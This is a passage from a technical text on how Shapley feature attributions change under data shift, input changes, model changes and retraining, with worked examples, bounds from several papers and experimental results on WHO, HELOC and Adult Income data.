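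The three-model example shows why. With $\mathcal Z$ limited to $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, ManifoldShap discards the splices $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which leaves exactly the conditional calculation, so all three models get attributions of 0.25 and 0.25. When the data manifold is thin, ManifoldShap offers no compromise between the two approaches. Making the region too small also distorts the attributions. In a test where $x_2$ followed a sine wave of $x_1$, ManifoldShap's values for the unused feature were no longer centred on 0 once the region covered only 80% of the data.

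The correlation experiment used a new region for each value of $\rho$, so it doesn't show what happens when the region is out of date. A calculation for the same normal features gives some idea. If an analyst fits the smallest region that holds 99% of the data when the correlation is 0.85, and the correlation then falls to 0, about a quarter of the new inputs lie outside the region, even though each feature's distribution is unchanged.

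ManifoldShap isn't defined for inputs outside $\mathcal Z$, because the explained input has to lie in that region. One of the proposed algorithms keeps drawing splices until it finds one inside the region. If the input is outside and every feature is known, every splice is the input itself, so the program would never finish. A version that weights splices by a classifier's score would return an answer, but it could be as misleading as the old conditional estimate. An explicit refusal seems preferable, since the user at least learns that the input is new. The method compares inputs inside the region only with old kinds of cases, which leaves out part of the current population, and the user may not have intended that choice of reference data.

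### Sparse data or wrong assumptions

Zhao and colleagues offer a way to describe these failures together. They take the true conditional attribution as the target and split an estimate's error into two parts. Let $\hat v_N$ be the value function estimated from $N$ records, $\hat v_\infty$ the result the same method would reach with unlimited records, and $v$ the true conditional value function. Then

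$$\phi(\hat v_N)-\phi(v)=\underbrace{\phi(\hat v_N)-\phi(\hat v_\infty)}_{\text{observation bias}}+\underbrace{\phi(\hat v_\infty)-\phi(v)}_{\text{structural bias}}.$$

Observation bias comes from having too few records, and structural bias comes from assumptions that are wrong however many records there are.

Exact matching has no structural bias but can have very large observation bias. Suppose the model is $10x_2$, the features are independent, and one record among 100 has the unusual value $x_1=5$ along with $x_2=1$. Its prediction is 10. Exact matching on $x_1=5$ finds only that record, so it estimates the expected prediction given $x_1=5$ as 10 and gives $x_1$ an attribution of about 5, even though the model doesn't use $x_1$. The marginal method needs fewer records because it assumes that known and unknown features are independent. If they are not, it has structural bias, and more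 records won't bring it closer to the conditional answer. That difference is not an error if the goal is to compute marginal values.

On the bike rental and Census Income data, the marginal method's observation bias levelled off at about 1,000 records. The supervised surrogate needed far more, and on Census Income its bias was still much higher than the other methods' at 10,000 records. The surrogate did give credit to both hours and minutes in the earlier example, though not the equal credit it should have given.

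A distribution shift adds another error. If an analyst fits the estimator to old data and explains new cases, the target changes from $v_{\text{old}}$ to $v_{\text{new}}$, and the total error gains the term $\phi(v_{\text{old}})-\phi(v_{\text{new}})$, which collecting more old records doesn't reduce. In the normal example with $f(x)=x_1$, if the correlation falls from 0.85 to 0, the attribution to the unused feature is off by $0.425x_2$, even if the estimator matched $v_{\text{old}}$ exactly.

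Refitting to new data removes this error, but new records are usually scarce just after a shift. How many are needed depends on the assumptions. An analyst who assumes normal features only has to estimate the new correlation. With 100 new records, the standard error is about 0.1, so the typical error in the attribution is about $0.05|x_2|$, far less than the error from keeping the old estimator. With exact matching on continuous values, every record matches only itself, and the unused feature gets half the credit however many records arrive. The normal assumption makes the quick recovery possible, but if the new relation between the features is curved, it leaves a bias that more records won't remove.

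## How far can a shift move an attribution?

In the examples so far, a shift sometimes left an attribution alone and sometimes reversed its sign. A bound gives the furthest an attribution can move when the data, the explained input or the model changes by a known amount. For data, a common measure of that amount is the total variation distance (TV). For two distributions $P$ and $Q$, it is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of inputs, which equals half the sum of the differences over single inputs:

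$$d_{\text{TV}}(P,Q)=\max_A|P(A)-Q(A)|=\tfrac12\sum_x|P(x)-Q(x)|.$$

For continuous features, an integral over densities replaces the sum. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. It is also the smallest share of a population that must be replaced to turn $P$ into $Q$, which makes the first bound easy to derive.

### A bound for marginal attributions

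Suppose the model returns a probability, so $f$ lies between 0 and 1, and the reference distribution changes from $R$ to $R'$ while the model and the explained input stay the same. Turning $R$ into $R'$ means replacing a share $d_{\text{TV}}$ of the reference rows. Each replacement changes the model's output by at most 1, so the average output changes by at most $d_{\text{TV}}$. The marginal method overwrites the columns in $S$ before it runs the model, but the same argument still works, and for every coalition

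$$|v_{R'}(S)-v_R(S)|\le d_{\text{TV}}(R,R').$$

An attribution is a weighted average of differences $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$. In the worst case the two values move in opposite directions, so

$$|\phi_i(x;R')-\phi_i(x;R)|\le 2\,d_{\text{TV}}(R,R').$$

The value of the full coalition is the prediction itself, which the shift doesn't change. That coalition appears in only one term, which has weight $1/d$, so the factor 2 can be reduced to $2-1/d$.

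The hiring model that recommends every man and no woman provides a quick check of the bound. Replacing the real applicant pool with one where all four combinations of sex and lifting are equally likely is a shift of 0.4 in total variation distance. The attribution for being male rose from 0.10 to 0.50, a change of 0.40, which is within the bound of 0.60 for two features.

If the model's outputs lie between $a$ and $b$, the bound is multiplied by $b-a$. If the outputs are unbounded, there is no bound, so explaining log-odds instead of probabilities gives up the guarantee. For the unbounded model $f(x)=2x_1+x_2$, replacing one reference row in a thousand with one where $x_1=10{,}000$ raises the mean of $x_1$ by about 10 and lowers its attribution by about 20, although the TV is only 0.001.

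### Conditional attributions can jump

No constant multiple of the total variation (TV) distance bounds the change in a conditional Shapley attribution. Let $f(x)=x_2$, and let $x_1=1$ with probability 0.01. Whenever $x_1=0$, $x_2=0$ as well. When $x_1=1$, the probability that $x_2=1$ is 0.9 before the shift and 0.1 after it. The shift moves 0.8% of the probability mass, so the TV distance is 0.008. For the input $(1,1)$, the attribution to $x_1$ falls from 0.4455 to 0.0495, and the attribution to $x_2$ rises from 0.5455 to 0.9495.

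| Attribution at (1,1) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional, feature 1 | 0.446 | 0.050 |
| Conditional, feature 2 | 0.546 | 0.950 |
| Marginal, feature 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Marginal, feature 2 | 0.991 | 0.999 |

The conditional value of knowing only $x_1$ falls from 0.9 to 0.1, which lowers feature 1's attribution by about half as much. This change in attribution is about 50 times the TV, whereas the marginal attribution of feature 2 changes by exactly the TV. If $x_1=1$ has probability $q$ instead of 0.01, the TV is $0.8q$ and feature 1's attribution falls by $0.4(1-q)$. As $q$ approaches zero, the TV also approaches zero, but the fall in feature 1's attribution approaches 0.4.

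The cause is that conditioning looks only at the cases that match the known features. If those known values have probability $p(x_S)$ in the population, before or after the shift, whichever is larger, then

$$|\Delta v_{\text{cond}}(S)|\le\frac{d_{\text{TV}}}{p(x_S)}.$$

In the example this gives $0.008/0.01=0.8$, exactly how far $v(\{1\})$ moved. So a bound exists when the known values are common, but for continuous features $p(x_S)$ is 0 and the bound is infinite.

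Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations*, prove the same pair of results for two kinds of plot that analysts use to study one feature at a time. A partial dependence plot shows the marginal value function for a single known feature, and a conditional dependence plot shows the conditional one. If $|f|\le B$, the first moves by at most $2B$ times the TV between the distributions of the remaining features. The second moves by at most $2B$ times the TV between their conditional distributions given the known value. (For a probability, $B=1$ gives twice the bound above. Subtracting 1/2 from every output brings $B$ down to 1/2 and removes the discrepancy.)

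The researchers also tested how far an attacker could move an explanation within the bounds. They took trained neural networks for three datasets and used a genetic algorithm to alter influential features in the data behind the plot, aiming to move one point on the plot as far as possible. On the Pima diabetes data, with 768 patients, the algorithm could drastically change the explanation in most cases. On a synthetic dataset it often achieved little. Partial dependence was more robust than conditional dependence on average, as the example would suggest. The comparison with the bounds is rougher because the researchers had to estimate both the TV distance and the conditional distributions, and they warn that these estimates are prone to error.

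Conditional attributions change much less on average over a population than they can for a single input. The largest changes occur at rare inputs, so averaging offsets the division by $p(x_S)$. For inputs drawn from the old population, the average change in a conditional value is at most $2d_{\text{TV}}$, so the average change in an attribution is at most $4d_{\text{TV}}$. In the example, feature 1's attribution changes by 0.396 for one person in a hundred and by 0.004 for everyone else, an average of about 0.008.

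*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) contains a related theorem about global importance, which measures how much a feature reduces the squared error when one predicts the model's output from partial information. If each feature has the same marginal distribution before and after the shift, and some further conditions hold, a feature's importance changes by at most a constant times the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions. The theorem doesn't cover the example, because $x_2=1$ becomes rarer, but global importance behaves similarly there. Feature 1's importance falls from 0.0040 to 0.00005, which is a smaller absolute change than the TV but a 99% relative loss. A small absolute bound can therefore still allow a feature that matters only to a few people to lose almost all of its importance.

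### When the explained input changes

*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) studies methods that remove features and summarise the effect on the model's output. These methods include Shapley attributions and leave-one-out, which removes one feature at a time. The paper considers three ways of removing a feature: replacing it with a fixed baseline value, drawing it from its marginal distribution, or drawing it from its distribution conditional on the remaining features.

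Their first theorem keeps the model and the data fixed and moves the input from $x$ to $x'$. It assumes that the model is Lipschitz continuous, which means that some constant $L$ limits how steeply the output can change:

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\,\|x-x'\|\quad\text{for all }x,x'.$$

With baseline or marginal removal, every value function inherits the same $L$, because averaging a model over fixed substitutes cannot make it steeper. Each attribution combines pairs of values, so it changes by at most $2L\|x-x'\|$. Taking the straight-line distance over $d$ attributions gives

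$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|\le 2\sqrt d\,L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

With conditional removal, moving the known features also changes the distribution from which the method draws the unknown ones. Lin and colleagues therefore also assume that the model's outputs satisfy $|f|\le B$ and that, for some constant $M$, the conditional distributions given $x_S$ and $x'_S$ differ by at most $M\|x_S-x'_S\|$ in total variation distance. The factor $L$ then becomes $L+2BM$.

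For independent features $M=0$ and the bounds agree. For two standard normal features with correlation $r\ge0$, the formula they derive gives

$$M=\tfrac12\sqrt{\frac{2r}{1-r^2}},$$

which is about 1.2 at $r=0.85$ and 5.0 at $r=0.99$. For a probability, the extra term $2BM$ is then about 2.5 and 10.

These bounds also limit how far average attributions move when the population changes but the reference data stay the same. The Wasserstein distance, $W_1$, is the smallest average distance within pairs that can be achieved by matching each old input with a new one. Since the theorem applies to every pair, the average attributions of the two populations differ by at most $2\sqrt d\,L\,W_1$. Sengupta and colleagues' bound on average drift, mentioned earlier, is of this general kind.

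The tradeoff is a very loose bound. For $f(x)=2x_1+x_2$, $L$ is $\sqrt5\approx2.2$, and the theorem's bound on the change in the marginal attributions is 6.3 times the change in the input, while the true maximum is 2 times. For a linear model with 100 features and all coefficients equal to 1, the bound is 200 times and the true maximum is 1.

Lin and colleagues checked the theorem on synthetic data with four normal features, two of them correlated, and a logistic regression trained on 500 examples. They explained 50 inputs before and after random changes of up to 2 in length, and recorded the largest change in the attributions at each length. Every observed maximum lay below the theoretical bound. Scaling the model's coefficients scaled the observed slope by about the same factor. Conditional removal became less stable as the correlation rose. When the two features were identical, the conditional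 bound was infinite, but the observed changes stayed finite. They attribute this gap to a loose inequality in their derivation of $M$.

The role of $L$ suggests that weight decay could help, because this penalty on large weights during training tends to make a network less steep. On a white wine dataset and three image datasets, networks trained with more weight decay had more stable Shapley attributions. On the wine data and MNIST digits, this also held for correlations between attributions, which ignore their size, so smaller attributions in flatter models would not fully explain it. Accuracy changed little on three of the four datasets, but strong weight decay reduced it on the fourth.

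Replacing the Shapley value with another summary of the value function would help less. By one standard measure, no linear rule is less sensitive to errors in the value function if its attributions add up to the prediction minus the base value and each stays within the range of that feature's contributions. The Banzhaf value, which weights all coalitions equally, is less sensitive, but its attributions don't generally add up to that difference.

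### When the model changes

The second theorem of Lin and colleagues fixes the input and the data and replaces the model $f$ by another model $g$:

$$\|\phi_f(x)-\phi_g(x)\|\le 2\sqrt d\,\max_z|f(z)-g(z)|.$$

For baseline and marginal removal, the maximum is taken over every possible input. For conditional removal, it is taken only over inputs that can occur, so models that agree on all those inputs get identical attributions. One test of this used two logistic regressions, with coefficients $(5,0,3,1)$ and $(0,5,3,1)$, on data where the first two features were identical. The two models' conditional attributions hardly differed, while their baseline and marginal attributions could differ a lot. This gap between the removal methods narrowed as the correlation between the first two features fell below 1 and the models began to disagree on inputs that can occur.

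An intermediate result uses the share of unrealistic splices to limit how far two models' values for a coalition can differ. If the models agree on a region that contains a share $Q$ of the inputs queried for that coalition, and their outputs lie between 0 and 1, the values differ by at most $1-Q$. In the Census Income experiment described earlier, a classifier flagged 45% of spliced inputs as out of distribution. The marginal values of two income models that agreed on every input the classifier accepted could therefore differ by up to 0.45 on average over the splices in that test.

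A maximum over possible inputs is a demanding measure, since one very rare disagreement counts in full. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, use the root-mean-square difference between predictions instead, so disagreements count in proportion to how often they occur. For exact conditional Shapley values they prove

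$$\sqrt{\mathbb E\,\|\phi_f(X)-\phi_g(X)\|^2}\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb E\,[f(X)-g(X)]^2},$$

where $X$ follows the data distribution. If two models' predictions typically differ by 0.01, their conditional attributions typically differ by no more than 0.01, taken over all features together. The factor $2\sqrt d$ has gone. The proof relies on the fact that averaging the difference $f-g$ over the unknown features can only reduce its root-mean-square size.

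The result doesn't guarantee stable attributions for every individual. Yeh and colleagues showed that a disagreement confined to low-density inputs can dominate the conditional values of someone with rare features, who barely affects the average in the formula.

Marginal attributions have no such guarantee when features are dependent. In one example from Miroshnikov and colleagues, two features are noisy copies of the same quantity, $X_1=Z+\varepsilon_1$ and $X_2=Z+\varepsilon_2$, and a third is independent of both. All have mean 0. Let $Z$ have a standard deviation of 1 and each noise term 0.1. The predictions of the models $x_1+x_2+x_3$ and $2x_1+x_3$ then differ by $\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_1$, typically about 0.14. The marginal attributions of the first two features are $X_1$ and $X_2$ under the first model and $2X_1$ and 0 under the second, so each typically changes by about 1. Reducing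 the noise brings the predictions closer together but barely narrows the gap between the attributions. The conditional attributions of the same two features change by only about 0.07 each.

A more extreme case is the model $(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt\delta$, where $\delta$ is the standard deviation of the noise. With $\delta=0.01$, the typical size of its predictions is 0.14, but that of each marginal attribution is 10. As $\delta$ falls towards 0, the predictions shrink towards 0 and the attributions grow without limit.

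Splicing can produce some combinations of feature values more often than they occur in the data. Roughly, if the ratio of the first frequency to the second has no upper limit for some pair of features, a model change that hardly affects predictions on the data can move the marginal attributions arbitrarily far. The three-model example is the extreme case, because its splices produce combinations that never occur in the data. Marginal attributions do vary continuously with the model if the distance between models also includes their disagreement on spliced inputs.

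Miroshnikov and colleagues propose restoring stability by grouping dependent features and treating each group as one player. If the groups are independent, their marginal and conditional attributions coincide, so the guarantee for conditional attributions covers both. In the noisy-copies example, the first two features together get $X_1+X_2$ under one model and $2X_1$ under the other, which again differ by only about 0.14. However, the grouped attribution no longer shows which of the two copies the model uses.

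Conditional attributions are the stable ones in the theorem, although a shift of 0.008 moved one of them by 0.396 in the counterexample, because the theorem varies the model and the counterexample varies the data distribution. A conditional value is an average of the model's output, with weights set by the data distribution. When those weights are fixed, a small change in the model makes a small difference for most people. The counterexample's shift almost reversed the weights among the few cases with $x_1=1$. The theorem also averages the change over the population, whereas the counterexample measures it at a single input.

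Marginal attributions have the opposite weakness. Their bound covers changes in the reference data, but they can shift when the model changes in ways that barely affect its predictions. An analyst therefore has a reason to prefer marginal values when the population is expected to shift under a fixed model, and conditional values when comparing models with nearly equal predictions, though neither choice is safe if the population and the model change together.

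### Hidden errors in a simplified explanation

People often use an explanation as a surrogate, a simplified stand-in for the model. A lender might conclude from many attributions that each extra 1,000 of income raises the approval score by 0.01, and then apply that rule to new applicants. A shift can make the rule fail without changing any of the original model's attributions.

Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves a theorem about this. Let the accurate model and the surrogate have average losses on the training distribution $P$ that differ by at most $\varepsilon_0$, and let there be a region $A$ where the surrogate's average loss is higher by at least $\delta$. Now mix in more cases from $A$:

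$$\tilde P=(1-\lambda)P+\lambda P(\cdot\mid A).$$

This shift has a TV of at most $\lambda$. The surrogate's excess loss under $\tilde P$ is $1-\lambda$ times its excess under $P$, which is no lower than $-\varepsilon_0$, plus $\lambda$ times its excess within $A$. The total is therefore at least

$$\lambda\delta-\varepsilon_0.$$

If losses lie between 0 and $B$, the accurate model's own loss changes by at most $\lambda B$.

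Suppose the income rule misclassifies all self-employed applicants, who make up 1% of the training data, while the model classifies everyone correctly. The rule's excess error is 1%, which could easily go undetected in an ordinary accuracy test. With $\lambda=0.1$, self-employed applicants become 10.9% of the population, and the rule's excess error rises to the same figure, above the theorem's guaranteed minimum of 9%.

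Li's conclusion that a small shift is enough to expose any single simplified explanation somewhat overstates the theorem. The excess loss grows in proportion to $\lambda$, so a large failure needs a large reweighting or a very large error within $A$. In the example, the self-employed share had to grow elevenfold, and there was no amplification like the fiftyfold one in the conditional counterexample. The theorem also applies to predictions made from an explanation, so it doesn't bound Shapley attributions. It is useful in practice as a warning that good average agreement on old data is weak evidence of agreement on rare groups.

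### Which bounds can be computed?

The bounds differ a great deal in what an analyst has to know before using them.

| Change | Attributions | Bound | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference data | Marginal | $2d_{\text{TV}}$ per feature, for probabilities | An upper limit on the TV |
| Reference data | Conditional | None that holds for every input | – |
| Explained input | Marginal | $2\sqrt d\,L$ times the change | The steepest slope anywhere |
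| Explained input | Conditional | $2\sqrt d\,(L+2BM)$ times the change | Also $M$, for every coalition |
| Model | Conditional | Typical change in predictions | Predictions of both models on real data |

The last bound is by far the most practical. It needs no labels and has no unknown constant, and a sample of a few thousand inputs gives a good estimate of its right-hand side. It covers only exact conditional values, so any error in estimating them must be added. The sample must also come from the population of interest, so after a shift the old test set gives the wrong average.

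The corresponding marginal theorem replaces real inputs with a mixture of splices in which every coalition has equal weight. An analyst can also compute the difference between the models on this mixture, but the constant multiplying it grows quickly with the number of features. For Shapley values, the constant for each feature is about 7 with 10 features and about 105 with 20. With 20 features, a typical difference of 0.01 between the models would allow a typical change of about 1 in each attribution, so the bound is useless when the models output probabilities.

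The TV bound is practical when the analyst controls the shift. If a lender replaces 5% of its reference file, the TV is at most 0.05 and no attribution of a predicted probability can move by more than 0.10. Estimating the TV from two samples is much harder. A classifier trained to distinguish old rows from new ones gives only a lower limit on the TV, and bounding the attributions requires an upper limit. For example, if the classifier is right 70% of the time on equal numbers of unseen old and new rows, the TV is at least about 0.4, but a better classifier might show that it is larger.

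The TV also grows with the number of features. If the mean of each of $d$ independent normal features shifts by 0.2 standard deviations, the TV is about 0.08 for one feature and 0.68 for 100. With 100 features, the bound on the change in an attribution is 1.37, even though an attribution of a probability always lies between −1 and 1. Someone who already has both reference sets can skip the bound and compute the marginal attributions with each set.

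If the likely range of the new data is known before they arrive, the search over corners by Cifuentes and colleagues gives exact limits instead of a worst case over all models. In their three-feature example, lowering $p_z$ from 3/4 to 1/4 changed the attribution of $z$ by 0.17. This shift has a TV of 0.5, so the general bound allows a change of up to 0.83, even with the smaller factor $2-1/d$. The exact search works only under the restrictions described earlier.

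The Lipschitz bounds are the hardest to use. A decision tree's output jumps at its splits, so $L$ is infinite and the theorem gives no useful bound for the tree ensembles that people most often explain with SHAP. $L$ takes a lot of computation for neural networks, and $M$ is rarely available outside simple distributions. Even in the synthetic experiment, where the constants were known, the coefficients that generated the labels give a marginal bound of about 5.9 times the change in the input. Two lists of four attributions of a probability can never be more than 4 apart, so the bound is uninformative once the input moves more than about 0.7.

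*TRACE* (2026) estimates the same unknowns to bound how much a model's error can change under covariate shift. It replaces the Wasserstein distance between populations with a faster approximation computed on learned features, and the global $L$ with a high quantile, such as the 99th percentile, of the model's slopes at held-out examples. The same substitutions would make the bound on average attributions computable for a neural network, but it would no longer be a guarantee, because a shift can bring in inputs where the model is steeper than at almost any held-out example.

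## What happens when the model is retrained on shifted data?

*On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (Meyer, Ley and colleagues, 2023) examines how much retraining changes a model and which training choices keep the change small. The bounds in the previous section start from a known difference between two models. The paper argues that attributions should survive retraining, using the example of a lender that rejects a loan application and tells the applicant that her low income was the main reason. She finds a better-paid job and applies again a year later. By then the lender has retrained its model on newer records and her credit score is the decisive factor, so the higher income helps less than she had reason to expect.

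### Why equal accuracy doesn't mean equal attributions

Models can be equally accurate and still rely on different features, as in the earlier three-model example. Ordinary linear regression shows how easily this happens. Suppose a lender predicts a repayment score that equals 0.5 times income plus 0.4 times credit score, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Both features have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation $r$. If the lender fits the model to $n$ records, the difference between the two estimated coefficients has a standard deviation of about

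$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n(1-r)}}.$$

With 500 records and a correlation of $r=0.95$ between income and credit score, the standard error of the estimated difference is 0.28, much larger than the true difference of 0.1. Retraining on 500 fresh records from the same population therefore ranks credit score above income about 36% of the time, compared with 6% if the features were uncorrelated. Estimation error adds about 0.4% to the average squared error of the predictions in both cases, so an accuracy test would not distinguish them.

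Covariate shift can also change a retrained model systematically. If the true relation is $y=x^2$ and the lender fits a straight line to normally distributed inputs with mean $\mu$, the best slope is $2\mu$. When the mean moves from 1 to 2, the slope rises from 2 to 4, although the relation between $x$ and $y$ has not changed. A model flexible enough to fit the curve would not need to change in this way.

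*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful (it matches the importances in the model), stable (it stays the same after retraining) and complete (it puts every pair of features in order) at once. Suppose one training run produces a model that relies more on income, and another produces one that relies more on the debt-to-income ratio. A single ranking that was faithful to both models would have to put each feature above the other, which is impossible.

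Caraker and colleagues found attributions that were unstable from one model to another in 68% of 77 public datasets, and they suspect the true share is higher because their survey had limited power to detect instability. They measured each feature's overall importance, such as its average absolute SHAP value, so the 68% is not the share of individual explanations that change.

The type of model matters too. Gradient boosting builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. If the first tree splits on income, it captures much of the information that income shares with the debt-to-income ratio, so later trees gain less by splitting on the ratio. Under simplifying assumptions, Caraker and colleagues derive that the favoured feature looks more important than an equally relevant one by a factor of $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is their correlation. At $\rho=0.8$ the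 factor is 2.8, though an empirical correction to the formula makes it smaller. Which feature is favoured can depend on the random seed. In random forests, which build their trees independently, the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows.

Caraker and colleagues also prove that conditional attributions have the same problem when features have equal causal effects. This is compatible with Miroshnikov and colleagues' bound on changes in conditional attributions, because a tiny change can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied features.

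### From a change in the data to a change in the parameters

Meyer and colleagues analyse a network that a developer first trains on a dataset $\mathcal D_1$ and then fine-tunes on $\mathcal D_2$, which means that training continues from the old parameters. To measure the shift, they pair each old record with a new one so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible:

$$d(\mathcal D_1,\mathcal D_2)=\min_\pi\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\|x_i-x'_{\pi(i)}\|,$$

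where $\pi$ is a way of pairing the $N$ records in each dataset. (Their formal definition uses the sum, but the proof uses the average.) If three applicants earned 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000 in the old data and three earn 50,000, 32,000 and 41,000 in the new data, the best pairing has differences of 2,000, 1,000 and 0, so the distance is 1,000.

Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the network's parameters before and after fine-tuning, and let $L$ limit how steeply the first model's loss can change with the input. Training includes weight decay, with a penalty of $\gamma\|\theta\|^2$. The theorem is

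$$\|\theta_2-\theta_1\|\le\sqrt{\frac{L\,d(\mathcal D_1,\mathcal D_2)}{\gamma}}+C.$$

The proof bounds the old model's loss on the new data from above and below. Moving each old record to its paired new one raises the old model's average loss by at most $L\,d$. But weight decay makes the loss curve upwards in every direction around the new optimum, so the old parameters, at a distance $\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|$ from it, have a loss at least $\gamma\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|^2$ higher. Both bounds can hold only if the old parameters are close to the new ones. Quadrupling $\gamma$ halves the first term of the bound on the parameter distance, and quadrupling the distance between datasets doubles that term.

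The constant $C$ comes from any difference between the lowest losses achievable on the two datasets. Meyer and colleagues expect $C$ to be very small in practice, but calculating it involves dividing by $\gamma$, so a small $\gamma$ can make it large. With $\gamma=0.001$, a loss difference of 0.01 makes $C$ about 3.2, roughly twice the total parameter change they measured when fine-tuning with that $\gamma$ on their life-expectancy data.

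The theorem assumes that the loss is quadratic near the new optimum and that training finds a unique minimum. Neural networks usually have many minima, although fine-tuning makes it more plausible that the new one is near the old one. As stated, the theorem also can't cover a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, because its distance compares only inputs. If every input stayed the same and every label flipped, the distance would be 0, even though the change should reverse the model. The proof needs a distance that includes the labels.

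### From parameters to explanations

Meyer and colleagues' theory covers only gradient explanations, which list how fast the output changes with each feature at the explained input. On average over inputs, the change in the gradient is at most the change in the parameters times a factor $K$, which measures how sensitive the gradient is to the parameters:

$$\mathbb E\,\|\nabla_xf_2(x)-\nabla_xf_1(x)\|\le K\,\|\theta_2-\theta_1\|.$$

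For a network with one hidden layer and independent standard normal inputs, they show that $K$ is at most the average, over the parameters between $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, of

$$\|\theta\|+\beta\,\varphi(\theta).$$

Here $\varphi(\theta)$ is another measure of the size of the weights, and $\beta$ limits the curvature of the activation function, the nonlinear step that each unit applies. ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it has a sharp corner at 0. Softplus rounds off that corner, and a smaller $\beta$ makes the bend gentler.

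The theory covers gradients, and SHAP appears only in the experiments. The theory carries over to SHAP for a linear model, because the gradient is the list of coefficients. With fixed reference data, a change in $\beta_i$ changes the marginal attribution of feature $i$ by that amount times $x_i-\mu_i$, where $x_i$ is the applicant's value and $\mu_i$ is the reference mean. The theory may not carry over for a nonlinear model, because SHAP also depends on the model's outputs far from the applicant's values. Two models could have the same gradient at those values and still give the applicant very different SHAP values.

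### How often do SHAP's leading features survive?

The experiments use three datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. The WHO data have 2,928 records and 18 features, and the task is to predict whether a country's life expectancy is above the global median. HELOC has 9,871 credit applicants and 23 features, and the version of Adult Income used here has 32,561 people and six features. For HELOC and Adult Income, Meyer and colleagues simulated a shift by adding normally distributed noise to the training records. For the WHO data, they also tested a real change over time, comparing a model trained on records from before 2012 with one trained on the full dataset.

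All networks had five layers of 50 units. For the SHAP comparisons, the researchers retrained each network from scratch instead of fine-tuning it. They repeated every experiment ten times, and in each noise trial they compared one original model with ten retrained ones. They ran KernelSHAP on 100 random test cases and compared the $k$ features with the largest absolute attributions.

The table gives their results for ReLU networks with weight decay of 0.001. HELOC and Adult had noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. "Shared" is the average fraction of one model's leading features that were also leading features in the other, with the same sign. "Signs kept" is the fraction of cases in which no leading feature of either model had a different sign in the other. "Identical" is the fraction of cases in which both models had the same leading features with the same signs, in any order.

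| Dataset | $k$ | Shared | Signs kept | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | 3 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| WHO | 5 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| HELOC | 3 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| HELOC | 5 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Adult | 3 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Adult | 5 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

After retraining, a lender that had told HELOC applicants their three main factors would have to revise the list for about 81% of them. The signs of the attributions were more stable, so a feature that had counted against an applicant usually still did, even if it was no longer among the top three.

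The high scores on Adult are weaker evidence of stability than they seem, because the dataset has only six features. Any two sets of five share at least four, so the "shared" score for $k=5$ would be at least 0.8 if signs didn't count. On HELOC, which has 23 features, two random sets of five would share about 22% of their features on average, so a score of 0.70 is much better than chance.

Some of the disagreement is probably KernelSHAP's own sampling noise, which the experiment doesn't separate from the effect of retraining. Both trainings started from the same random weights, because earlier work had found that attributions change with the seed alone. A lender that retrains with a new seed should therefore expect even less agreement.

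### Which training choices helped, and what they cost

Stronger weight decay and smoother activations both made the features SHAP ranked highest more stable on the WHO data. The softplus networks had a weight decay of 0.001. An appendix gives scores for several settings but omits the value of $k$, and its scores for the default setting match neither WHO row above.

| Network | Shared | Signs kept | Identical |
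|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no weight decay | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| ReLU, weight decay 0.001 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| ReLU, weight decay 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| Softplus, $\beta=10$ | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Softplus, $\beta=5$ | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.28 |

The effect of weight decay looks far larger when measured as a distance between gradients. On the retrained WHO models, raising weight decay from 0.001 to 0.01 cut the average change in the gradient from 0.150 to 0.003, a factor of 50. Over the same range, the "shared" score for gradient explanations rose only from 0.64 to 0.73. Weight decay makes models flatter, so the distance probably fell largely because the gradients shrank, while agreement on the top features improved only modestly.

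Weight decay and softplus each lowered accuracy slightly. After retraining on the full WHO data, test accuracy was 93.7% without weight decay and 92.5% with weight decay of 0.01, so the error rate rose by about a fifth. Softplus with $\beta=5$ reached 92.6%. Meyer and colleagues recommend the strongest weight decay that doesn't hurt accuracy, along with the lowest possible $\beta$.

The bound also implies that fine-tuning should change the first model less if its loss changes little with small changes in the input. This suggests training the first model to be robust to such changes, but the experiments don't test that remedy separately.

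Lower learning rates, larger batches and fewer rounds of training also made explanations more stable on HELOC. Part of the reason may be that the original and retrained networks start from the same random weights, and both stay closer to those weights when they learn less. Stability that arises this way is not in itself a reason to trust the explanations.

Meyer and colleagues advise fine-tuning instead of retraining from scratch where possible. On the WHO data with weight decay of 0.001, fine-tuning changed both the parameters (1.53 against 3.50) and the gradients (0.122 against 0.150) less than retraining did. With weight decay of 0.01, fine-tuning changed the gradients more (0.010 against 0.003). The two experiments also trained for different lengths of time, so the evidence for this advice is mixed.

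The results for tree-based models are preliminary. With noise added to HELOC, random forests had much more stable explanations than single decision trees, and stronger regularisation made SHAP more stable for XGBoost. Shallower decision trees were more stable with a little noise, but this advantage could disappear with more noise.

### When the explanation should change

Weight decay reduces a model's response to real changes as well as to noise. Suppose the true relation is $y=bx$, where $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1. Minimising the average squared error plus $\gamma\theta^2$ gives a coefficient of

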